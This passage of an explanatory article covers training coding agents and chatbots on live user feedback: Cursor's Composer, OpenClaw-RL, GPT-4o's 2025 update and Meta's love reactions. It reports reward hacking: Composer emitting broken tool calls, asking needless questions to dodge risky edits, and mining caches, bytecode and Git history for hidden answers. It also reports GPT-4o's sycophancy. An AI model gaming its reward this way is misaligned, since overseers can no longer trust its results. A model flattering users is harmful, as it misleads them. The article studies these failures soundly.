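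Echo may also copy the code too early. It extracts the code when the developer leaves the gap, but she may not discover a mistake until she runs the program. In Liang and colleagues' data, half of the recorded editing histories lasted longer than 50 minutes. Mistakes in accepted suggestions are a particular problem, because if the developer overlooks one, the model is then trained on its own error.

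The anchors restrict which corrections Echo can learn from. According to Tencent Cloud's documentation, CodeBuddy also suggests changes to code away from the cursor. A correction away from the cursor may rewrite Echo's anchor text, and Echo would then treat the gap as finished.

Training coding agents would require a further change. A completion model only has to output the finished code, so that code is a complete target. An agent also has to choose which files to read, which commands to run and when to stop, and the finished code doesn't show how to make those choices. Dong and colleagues leave agents to future work, where they expect the target to become a whole sequence of actions. They also expect it to be difficult to tell which of the agent's proposals led to the final result when a task takes days or weeks.

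## Cursor Composer: reinforcement learning on live agent sessions

In March 2026, two months before Tencent published Echo, Cursor reported that it was training Composer, the model behind its coding agent, on users' reactions. Cursor first released Composer in October 2025 and trains it in the same kind of loop as Tab. Jackson and colleagues call this "real-time RL" and say it lets Cursor release an improved Composer as often as every five hours.

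### One reward for many actions

A Tab request leads to a single prediction, but an agent session might take 50 turns, according to Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs Composer during training. He gives this figure in *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview with him and Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a session as a task x and a series of actions a₁, a₂ and so on, each followed by the tools' output, y₁, y₂ and so on. The policy takes action i with probability π(aᵢ | x, a₁, y₁, … aᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁), so every choice depends on what the agent has already done and seen. If hᵢ stands for that history, the policy gradient from the section on Tab becomes

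∇J(θ) = E[ (R − b) · Σᵢ ∇ log π(aᵢ | hᵢ, θ) ]

Here R is the reward for the whole session and b is the baseline. Every action gets the same credit, R − b, whether or not it helped.

Suppose the agent's first attempt at the tax bug consists of ten actions, and R − b is −1 because the developer reverts the rounding edit. Training then makes all ten actions less probable, including the search that found the right file. Over many sessions this error mostly cancels out, because good searches also occur in sessions that end well, but it takes more sessions when more actions share one reward. Researchers call this difficulty in matching rewards to actions the credit assignment problem. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* points out that a single failed tool call among hundreds has very little effect on the final reward, so Cursor trained that version partly with textual hints placed at the point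 of the mistake.

Live feedback can be more specific than one score for the session. When a user reverts an edit, a company could penalise only the action that wrote the reverted lines. But the mistake may have come earlier, when the agent failed to check which other code used the rounding function. Cursor has not published how it divides credit among the actions in a live session.

### Why Cursor uses live sessions as well as simulations

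To make its simulated environments realistic, Cursor runs each one as a virtual machine with a full development setup, and a copy of Cursor's own servers handles the tool calls that need them. Even so, Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the model can sometimes detect a fake environment, and then behaves differently and tries tricks to get a better reward. The simulated environments also lack a user, which is Cursor's main reason for live training. Jackson and colleagues find research on simulated users promising, but any difference between a simulated user and a real one introduces error into the training.

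Live sessions avoid both problems, but Cursor can't train a model from scratch this way, because people only give feedback on a model they already find good enough to use. Composer therefore learns reasoning and tool use in simulation first. Dzhulgakov calls live training the "cherry on top", and Cassano hopes it will one day be a bigger part of training.

### From use to update in five hours

Each cycle starts in the editor, which records how users respond to the current checkpoint during their sessions. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions, converts the responses into rewards, and uses the rewards to update all the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' sessions. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the next cycle begins.

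Cursor keeps the reward secret. Cassano says only that it uses signs that a user was happy or sad about the model's output. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two such measures, which Cursor uses to test changes to the software around the model. One is the share of the agent's code still in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. For the other, a language model reads the user's reply to judge whether the work was good. A request for the next feature suggests that it was, and a pasted error message suggests that it wasn't. Cursor reports Composer's live results with very similar measures, so the reward may well use such measures too.

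Because the cycle is short, such measures can miss problems that appear later. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit with a rounding error could be rewarded weeks before the mistake shows up in monthly invoices.

### Why the batches are large and the data fresh

Users' reactions vary for many reasons besides the quality of the agent's work, so Cursor needs large batches to see progress. Suppose users keep the agent's edit in 80% of sessions when it edits immediately, and in 82% when it first reads the surrounding code. Cursor would need about 3,100 sessions of each kind for that difference to be twice its standard error, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A difference of one percentage point would require about 12,600 of each. At 100,000 tokens a session, a billion tokens contains only 10,000 sessions, and these cover every kind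 of task.

Simulation needs less data for the same comparison, because the model can make 16 or even 128 attempts at each task, according to Dzhulgakov.

Training on old data also risks pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps, according to Jackson and colleagues. Suppose users are happiest when the agent asks a clarifying question in 10% of sessions, and the current checkpoint asks in 5%. Its logs will show that sessions with questions went well, because it asked only in the most ambiguous cases. If Cursor kept training on those logs, the rate could rise to 20%, since they contain no sessions in which users found the questions unnecessary. New logs from a checkpoint that asks in 12% of sessions would show that the extra questions did not help.

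Cursor therefore keeps the live data fully or almost fully on-policy, which leaves hardware idle. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the GPUs are unused for much of the cycle, making live training "pretty inefficient". Simulated training avoids the wait by generating new rollouts while it updates the model, so its data is slightly older. A simulated training step takes 5 to 15 minutes, so 96 to 288 steps fit into a day, compared with fewer than five live updates at five hours a cycle.

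### What the A/B test found

Jackson and colleagues tested live training on Composer 1.5 with users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model. The share of agent edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%.

Cursor doesn't say whether these are relative changes. The latency figure must be, because latency is a time rather than a percentage, so the other two probably are as well. If 10% of sessions had led to a dissatisfied message, a relative fall of 3.13% would leave 9.7%, whereas a fall of 3.13 percentage points would leave 6.9%. In this example, a relative fall would mean that live training prevented a dissatisfied message in about one session in 320.

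The results also lack sample sizes and confidence intervals. If 60% of edits persisted before, which is close to the survival rate Baumann and colleagues measured for lines of code, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring the share to 61.4%. Distinguishing that rise from chance would require about 10,000 edits in each group. Doing the same for the fall in dissatisfied messages would require about 72,000 sessions per group, and more if the same users appear repeatedly. Cursor collects billions of tokens in a few hours, so it could reach such numbers, and the effects are probably real. But they are small, and nobody outside Cursor knows how many rounds of training produced them.

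The persistence rate can also rise without any edit getting better. Suppose the agent used to make 100 edits, of which 60 persisted. If it stops attempting 12 risky ones, half of which would have persisted, 54 of the remaining 88 persist. The rate rises from 60% to 61.4%, the same rise as in the test. Latency might also fall, since the agent writes less. Cursor would need to report the number of edits to rule this out, especially since Composer did learn to avoid risky edits at one point in its live training.

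Other changes can improve the same measures. In November 2025, Cursor reported that semantic search, which finds code by its meaning, raised code retention and reduced requests from dissatisfied users.

### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking in Composer's live training. The first involved invalid tool calls. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained one, so if Composer made an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail, the failure never entered the training data.

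If a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and Composer succeeds at a certain hard task 30% of the time, a proper attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. A broken call earns 0, which is better. If Cursor discards the example, training cannot reinforce the broken call directly, but it can do so indirectly. Each penalty for a proper attempt at a hard task shifts probability to the alternatives, and the broken call is the only alternative that training never penalises. On easy tasks, proper attempts earn positive rewards, so valid calls remain common.

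Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with broken calls and treating them as negative. If a broken call earns −1, it is worse than a proper attempt that earns −0.4. The fix also helps users directly, because failed calls stay in the agent's context and can make its later decisions worse, as Heule and Katz explain.

The second case was harder to detect because Cursor wants Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. But part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and code it didn't write could not lower the reward, so Composer began to ask questions instead of making risky edits. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in the reward meant the incentive never reversed, and that the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened.

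They don't explain the quirk, but a badly chosen baseline could cause it. Suppose Composer makes three equally common kinds of edit, which persist 90%, 70% and 50% of the time, and an edit earns 1 if it persists and 0 if it doesn't. If the baseline is the average reward, 0.7, training discourages the third kind, and Composer asks questions instead. If questions don't count towards the average, the average rises to 0.8, so training discourages the edits that persist 70% of the time too, and eventually Composer makes only the safest edits.

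Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward, which stabilised the editing rate, but it has not published the new reward. In the example, giving each question a fixed reward of 0.6 and including it in the average would be enough to fix the problem. A question would then be better than an edit with a 50% chance of persisting and worse than one with a 70% chance, however high the average rose.

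### Do real users make reward hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also less likely to succeed. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and are less forgiving. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. Both hacks, however, exploited a difference between the reward and what users wanted.

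Users' reactions did little to prevent either problem. Users may well have been annoyed when Composer broke a tool call, but Cursor discarded those examples, so the annoyance could not lower the model's reward. The reward also continued to favour unnecessary questions until Cursor's staff saw the editing rate fall and intervened.

Cursor found hacks in simulated tasks in much the same way. It used monitoring tools to find two during the training of Composer 2.5. In one task, the model recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct part of an outside library. In *Recursive Model Improvement*, a talk about Cursor's training, Robinson (2026) says that agents also looked for solutions in a project's Git history, the record of its earlier versions. In its tests, Cursor now removes the history before a run and restores it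 afterwards, which it can't do to a customer's project.

One part of Cursor's argument is stronger than these cases suggest, because live training rules out a class of hacks that simulation allows. The simulated hacks worked because each task had a hidden answer, which a real request usually doesn't have. A customer who had deleted a function by mistake would want the agent to recover it from the Git history. Live training does much less to prevent faults that users don't notice, such as the security flaws that Baumann and colleagues found in committed code.

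### Simulated training behind Composer 2 and 2.5

Cursor's largest published improvements came from simulation and from a better base model. The table shows Cursor's own measurements, in percent. SWE-bench Multilingual contains problems from public software projects in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench contains tasks that an agent solves through the command line.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
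|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Composer 1.5 is built on the same pretrained model as Composer 1. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor scaled up reinforcement learning by a factor of 20 for the newer version, and post-training used more compute than pretraining. Composer 1.5 scored 6.2 points higher than Composer 1 on CursorBench.

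Composer 2 gained another 17.1 points. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that has about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. Cursor first trained Kimi further on a large amount of data, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning in simulated environments. Cursor rewarded correctness, concise code and good engineering practice, and added further rewards for qualities such as coding style and communication.

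The *Composer 2 Technical Report* attributes the improvement over Kimi to these two stages. Rush says in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the paper covers the full training process, so live training probably contributed little or nothing directly to the 61.3. It's unclear whether the 44.2 for Composer 1.5 comes from the version Cursor first released or from one it had already updated on live data.

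Users may have contributed indirectly. Robinson describes an outer loop in which Cursor uses ratings, comments and A/B tests to find weaknesses, then designs tests and harder training tasks around them. The further pretraining may also have used customers' code. Sequoia Capital's interviewer suggested that Cursor had the data for it because the company sits in the middle of so much coding, and Cassano agreed. Neither he nor the technical report says how much of that data came from customers, although Cursor's session logs later went into the training of Grok 4.5.

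Simulation can also make an agent faster, which was the largest effect in the live test. For Composer 2, Cursor subtracted a penalty for effort from the reward:

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first 3 units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, the next 5 units add another 2, and the next 7 add 2 more. The penalty for extra effort is therefore greatest on easy tasks, and the agent can still work for a long time on hard ones. Cursor found that the model learned to save effort by making several tool calls at once.

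Cursor trained Composer 2.5 from the same base model as Composer 2, with 25 times as many synthetic tasks. It needed harder tasks because the model had begun to solve most of the existing ones. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program that has many tests. Composer must then rebuild the feature, and it receives a reward if the tests pass again. Cursor credits Composer 2.5's improvement to larger-scale training, more complex environments and new learning methods, and its announcement doesn't mention live training.

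CursorBench may favour Cursor's own models, since Cursor writes the tasks and runs the tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes its CursorBench scores from Cursor's public leaderboard. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 came third on several independent coding benchmarks, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but led on CursorBench when all the models ran at their default settings. Scores also depend on the test setup. Moonshot reports 73.0 for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which is almost eight points higher than Cursor measured and nearly as high as Composer 2's score.

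Benchmarks may also understate the gains from live training. Naman Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, says that tests on live users catch cases where the output looks correct to a grader but feels worse to a developer. So far the only published evidence for these gains is the A/B test on Composer 1.5, and Cursor has not compared live training with the same amount of extra training in simulation.

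### Longer tasks and rarer feedback

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work on longer tasks in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer, but they expect it to be clearer, because the user would judge a complete result instead of a single edit. For example, a developer can test a finished tax calculation by running a few orders through it, which is harder when only half the changes are in place.

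The clearer feedback would also be much less frequent. An agent that reports back every 15 minutes can get 16 responses in four hours, while one that reports only at the end gets one. With a sixteenth as many rewards, the random error in their average is four times as large, unless each reward is much less noisy. Each reward must also cover sixteen times as much work, which makes credit assignment harder. Composer 2 can already work through millions of tokens on one task by summarising its progress whenever its context fills up. In its simulated training, every token in such a chain, including the summaries, receives the same final reward.

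Longer tasks also don't fit into a five-hour cycle. If a task takes eight hours, Cursor may have replaced the checkpoint that started it before the user sees the result. A batch collected over five hours would consist mostly of short tasks, because the long ones would still be running. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that Cursor was shortening the cycle while it worked out stable settings, but would have to lengthen it again as tasks got longer.

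Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work. Live training suits this because the data comes from the people who will use the model. However, a single organisation may produce data too slowly. One that accounts for a thousandth of Composer's use might need up to 5,000 hours, or about seven months, to produce as much data as Cursor now collects in one cycle.

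## OpenClaw-RL and related experiments: learning from users' replies

Suppose the agent tries to fix the tax bug by editing `rounding.py`, and the developer clicks a thumbs-down button. The company learns that she was unhappy, but not why. If she writes "you edited the wrong file, the tax code is in `checkout.py`", it also learns what the agent should have done. Training on scores reduces both reactions to the same number. Ratings like the thumbs-down helped train chat models such as GPT-4o, and Cursor converts users' reactions into rewards for Composer. In 2026, several research groups tried to train models on the content of the reply as well.

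### One reply, two training signals

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that trains an agent while people use it. The software is built around OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and sends its requests to a server that hosts the model. Each new request contains the reaction to the model's previous response, and this reaction can be a user's message or a tool's output. A second model, the judge, reads the response and the reaction together and extracts up to two signals.

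One is a score. The judge votes several times on whether the response was good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0), and the majority vote becomes the reward. This works for almost any reaction, including a "thanks" or a repeated question.

The other signal is a hint, which the judge writes only if the user's reaction contains a useful correction. It wouldn't write one for "Thanks", but it might shorten the message about `checkout.py` to "edit `checkout.py`, not `rounding.py`". The system then calculates how seeing the hint would have changed the model's probability of producing the same response. By default, training gives the two signals equal weight.

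### Rereading the response with the correction in view

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the second signal in its simplest form. They have no judge and put the user's whole reply into the prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. It rereads the old one and computes the probability of every token twice, once without the reply and once with it. The training signal for token i is

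Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) / π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) ]

where x is the conversation before the response, y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the response, and o is the user's reply. Aᵢ replaces R − b in the policy gradient from the section on Composer, so every token now has its own value instead of sharing one. If the reply makes a token less likely, Aᵢ is negative and training lowers that token's probability. If the reply makes it more likely, training raises it.

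Suppose the agent's response is `edit rounding.py`, made up of the tokens `edit`, `rounding` and `.py`. The model gives `edit` a probability of 95% with or without the developer's reply, and `.py` 99%, so Aᵢ is 0 for both. The reply matters only for the file name:

| Possible token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rounding` | 60% | 5% | −2.48 |
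| `checkout` | 30% | 90% | +1.10 |
| `tax` | 6% | 3% | −0.69 |
| `invoice` | 4% | 2% | −0.69 |

The agent wrote `rounding`, so training makes that token less likely without changing the probabilities of the other two. A score of −1 would have made all three less likely.

The simplest form uses only the first row of the table, because it evaluates only the tokens the agent wrote. OpenClaw-RL compares the four most likely tokens at each position, so it also raises the probability of `checkout` directly. It limits each log ratio to between −1 and +1, because extreme ratios can destabilise training, and then multiplies the result by the token's original probability. In the example, `rounding` gets −1 × 0.6 = −0.6 and `checkout` gets 1 × 0.3 = +0.3.

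This kind of training suits live use because it needs only another pass of the model over the response, not a second attempt at the task. But the model must be able to use the correction. If it would still edit `rounding.py` after reading the complaint, the probabilities barely change and it learns almost nothing. The method can therefore only teach a model to do unprompted what it can already do when told.

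A reply may also contain information that the agent could not have known. For example, the developer might reply that the discount is a voucher, so the shop owes tax on the full price. The model is more likely to write a formula that ignores the discount when it can see this reply, and training then makes that formula more likely even for users who have never mentioned a voucher. It would be better to train the model to ask what kind of discount it is.

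### Hints from the developer of the model

Cursor used the same comparison of probabilities to train Composer 2.5, but with textual hints as the corrections instead of users' replies. In Cursor's example, the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives an error and carries on with other, valid calls. The hint is a list of the available tools. With the list in its context, the model gives the missing tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the list towards these, for that turn only. Cursor also used the method for coding style and communication, alongside the usual reward for the whole rollout. Cursor didn't say in its announcement how much the hints contributed to Composer 2.5's results.

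Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on open models in October 2026 and report results for each stage in *OPRD*. After an agent fails a task, their system builds reminders from the record of the attempt. One reminder summarises what the final tests found and stays in view throughout. Others apply to a single decision, for example where the agent ignored an error message. These mostly point to information the agent already had, which avoids the voucher problem. The system discards any reminder that reveals the reference solution. The training then compares probabilities with and without the reminders. When the agent passes the tests, it learns to repeat what it did.

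Luo and colleagues measured the average share of tasks solved on three versions of SWE-bench. The base model, Qwen3.5-4B, solved 36.6%. Fine-tuning on successful coding sessions raised this to 39.3%, and fine-tuning on examples of following reminders raised it to 41.6%. The final stage, which gives the method its name, raised it to 47.9%. That stage therefore contributed only 6.3 of the 11.3 points gained, and it combines reminders with imitation of successes. They varied the balance between the two from 1:4 to 4:1, but only a run without reminders would show how much the reminders add.

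The final result also depends on the model's ability to use a correction. Fine-tuning on reminders raised the share of reminders the model acted on from 49.3% to 77.1%. Without this stage, the final result was 44.3% instead of 47.9%.

### Simulated users with fixed preferences

Wang and colleagues write that OpenClaw-RL lets an agent improve simply by being used, but they simulated the users in their main experiment. A language model, Qwen3-32B, played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher who used the agent for school mathematics problems. The student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, without bold text or numbered lists. The teaching assistant wanted detailed grading of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted friendly comments. The first message of each session did not mention these preferences. The researchers counted the sessions before the agent's first response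 satisfied the user's preference three times in a row. The table shows averages over five trials.

| Method | Sessions needed, one model shared by all three users | Sessions needed, separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (memory) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (memory) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Hints alone did worst, though a correction might be expected to teach more than a score. Wang and colleagues point out that hints are available for fewer responses. Combining hints and scores worked best, but this depended on comparing several possible tokens. With only the token the agent wrote, the shared model needed 31.0 sessions instead of 10.3.

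Mem0 and Cognee store notes about the user and leave the model's weights unchanged. When each user had a separate model, these tools were as fast as the combined training. Their notes take up space in the model's context, which training avoids, but for simple preferences like these, a company might do just as well to write them down. Training had a clear lead only when the three users shared a model, which therefore learned from all their sessions.

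None of this involved programming. Wang and colleagues did train a coding agent with the same software, but its feedback came from test results and other program output.

### Real conversations from WildChat

Kleine Buening and colleagues used conversations with real users for their main experiment. They took 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat, which is a public collection of conversations between people and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. These contained about 50,000 model responses that the user had replied to. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores before and after training on this data. The last column shows its scores after training on a random sample of the same size from all of WildChat.

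| Benchmark | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but the responses in the logs came from other, mostly older models, so the data was entirely off-policy. The gains also depended on the replies. Training a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to copy the logged responses lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9. Learning from the replies instead raised the score to 46.1, but lowered the model's maths and coding score from 9.0 to 7.8.

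Kleine Buening and colleagues also used simulated users to study individual preferences. After 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual answers, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the user's preferences flipped after 250 interactions, the trained model soon reversed what it had learned. But Qwen3-8B both simulated the user and judged the answers, so the trained model may partly have learned Qwen3-8B's own preferences.

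### Lessons from many sessions

A correction can also combine the experience of several sessions. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, had a model read records of its own attempts and write general lessons from them. They then compared the model's token probabilities with and without the lessons, and trained the model to behave as if the lessons were in its context. The motivation is that a company can collect text from its customers' sessions but usually can't run new attempts on their computers, which this training doesn't require.

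The models in the experiment played two text games, Frozen Lake and Sokoban, without knowing the rules. There were no users, real or simulated. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box to a target on a small grid. One model solved 7.5% of the puzzles at first and 21.4% after one round of training on lessons. It solved only 7.8% when trained on the raw records instead.

A small model solved 31.1% of the Frozen Lake puzzles after learning from its own lessons, but only 22.7% after learning from a larger model's. Dong, Ye and colleagues suggest that the larger model's strategies may have been beyond the smaller one's abilities. If the same holds for coding, a company can't simply reuse the lessons from one model's sessions to train another. However, both games have fixed rules, so a correct lesson applies to every puzzle, while much of what an agent learns in one software project is wrong in the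 next.

### Noise in users' replies

A year earlier, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) had reported mixed results from real conversations. The researchers tested whether a model improves more if its training uses the content of users' feedback as well as whether it was positive or negative. The content helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. Requests to a coding agent are usually more like those in WildBench.

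The later methods deal with part of this problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues found in 24 example conversations that Aᵢ stayed close to zero when the user's next message was unrelated to the response. For instance, when a user who had asked for an email next asked for 27 × 4, the model learned almost nothing from the second request. A system that treats every message as a score lacks this protection against unrelated messages.

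With random conversations, their model's scores for answer preference and instruction-following still rose, but by about half as much as with selected conversations, and its maths and coding score fell by 0.6 points. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern, although the benchmarks differ and a change this small may be chance. Selecting conversations with clear feedback helps, and a large company has enough conversations to select strictly. WildFeedback keeps about 3% of WildChat, and at that rate a million conversations would still yield 30,000.

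OpenClaw-RL also filters replies, because its judge writes a hint only when it finds a correction. But the experiment used simulated users with fixed preferences, who give unusually clean feedback, so it is weak evidence of how the method handles noisy replies. A relevance filter also wouldn't catch a confident but wrong correction. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish honest feedback from attempts to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

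### What developers write to their agents

*Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,579 sessions with Cursor and GitHub Copilot that 899 developers had saved in public projects. A language model labeled each of the 74,998 messages with one or more purposes.

| Type of message | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Asks for a change to existing code | 24.84% |
| Reports a failure of any kind | 24.00% |
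| Redirects the AI when its code runs but misses the user's intent | 7.21% |
| Reports that an earlier fix failed | 3.76% |
| Confirms that something worked | 2.65% |

The failure reports, including those about failed fixes, and the redirections together make up 24% to 31% of messages, depending on how much the labels overlap. Baumann and colleagues found pushback at about half of all prompts to Claude Code, but they also counted interruptions, and Tang and colleagues excluded command-line agents like Claude Code.

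Users therefore provide plenty of negative feedback, but most of it is less specific than "you edited the wrong file". Developers usually describe a symptom, such as a table that doesn't update until they refresh the page, or paste an error message. Either is enough for a score, but the comparison of probabilities is useful only if the model can work out which part of its earlier code caused the problem. Only about one message in 14 redirects the AI towards what the user had wanted.

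Requests for changes are also hard to interpret, because some correct a misunderstanding while others reflect a change in the project or in what the developer wants. If she asks for a discount field and then decides to make it optional, the first version wasn't a mistake. The comparison may still penalise it, because her new message is closely related to the old code.

Developers reported failures nine times as often as they confirmed that something worked, so their replies provide much less evidence of success. The last response in a session also gets no reply, and 58% of sessions had three messages or fewer. A company that learns only from replies can't tell whether the developer was satisfied at that point or gave up, so it also needs signals such as whether the code remained in the codebase.

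### Simulating developers from recorded sessions

Recorded sessions could also become simulated environments with realistic users, but few sessions are suitable. Wu and colleagues got 109 tasks from 11,260 sessions in four collections. The yield was between 0.8% and 1.3% in every collection, so one poor source doesn't explain the low total. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a later attempt to simulate users from recorded sessions, has 89 tasks, even though it also searched a newer release of the largest collection.

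Wu and colleagues' simulated users respond to what the new agent does instead of repeating the recorded messages, so the team also scores how faithful each simulation is. Seventy percent of the score depends on whether the simulated user made all the original user's requests, and the rest on whether it avoided adding others. The score doesn't measure whether the simulated user is as patient as the original user or as good at spotting mistakes.

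These differences matter because, according to research cited in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), simulated users can be too cooperative and make agents look more successful than they are. A cooperative simulated user also gives the model more corrections to train on than a real user would. The simulated student in OpenClaw-RL asked for a revision every time the homework looked AI-written. A real student might remove the bold text by hand or close the window, leaving the model no reply to learn from.

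## GPT-4o and Meta's chat models: training on user ratings

Some of the best-documented attempts to train models on users' approval involve chat models. OpenAI and Meta both rewarded chat models for answers that users rated well, tested the resulting models on live traffic and described what went wrong. Coding agents such as Composer learn from similar signals.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

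On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers favoured pleasing users over advising them honestly. OpenAI's second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

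OpenAI trains these updates with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believes the new reward and several other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included using memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when tested alone.

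A simple calculation shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose a developer asks ChatGPT whether her tax formula is right, and it isn't. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the honest answer leads by

0.2(1 − w) − 0.4w = 0.2 − 0.6w.

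With a 25% weight on the ratings, the honest answer still leads by 0.05. If another change halved its lead on the primary reward, from 0.2 to 0.1, it would still lead by 0.05 with a 10% weight on the ratings. With a 25% weight, it would fall behind by 0.025, and training would start to favour flattery. OpenAI has not published its real weights or said what the primary reward measures.

The update did well in offline tests before release, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, although several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

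The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to improve. Cursor's test of live training may have a similar weakness, since its measures may also have been part of the reward.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and saw by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

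Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. It planned to let volunteers test updates early and to list known limitations with each update. In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but didn't say how it would measure that. OpenAI didn't say in either account whether it had stopped using the ratings as a reward.

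### Meta's love reactions

Meta has published far more detail. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with the Meta AI chatbot, whose users can mark a message with a heart, called a love reaction. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a model called P[Love] on a million examples, 100,000 of them with hearts, to predict how likely a response was to receive a heart. P[Love] can score any new response immediately, so training the chatbot doesn't have to wait for users to react.

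Meta chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week later. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of messages with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of being active. But happy users may both give more hearts and be more likely to stay. Even if hearts caused people to stay, the largest change in that share in the live test was 0.028 percentage points, which would hardly affect retention.

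P[Love] was one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, varying only the weight on P[Love], and compared them in a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version. The numbers of hearts in the table are calculated from the rates they report.

| Version | Weight on P[Love] | Hearts per million messages | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
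|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and 28% in the aggressive one. The 28% gain is very unlikely to be chance. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although the same user may have sent many.

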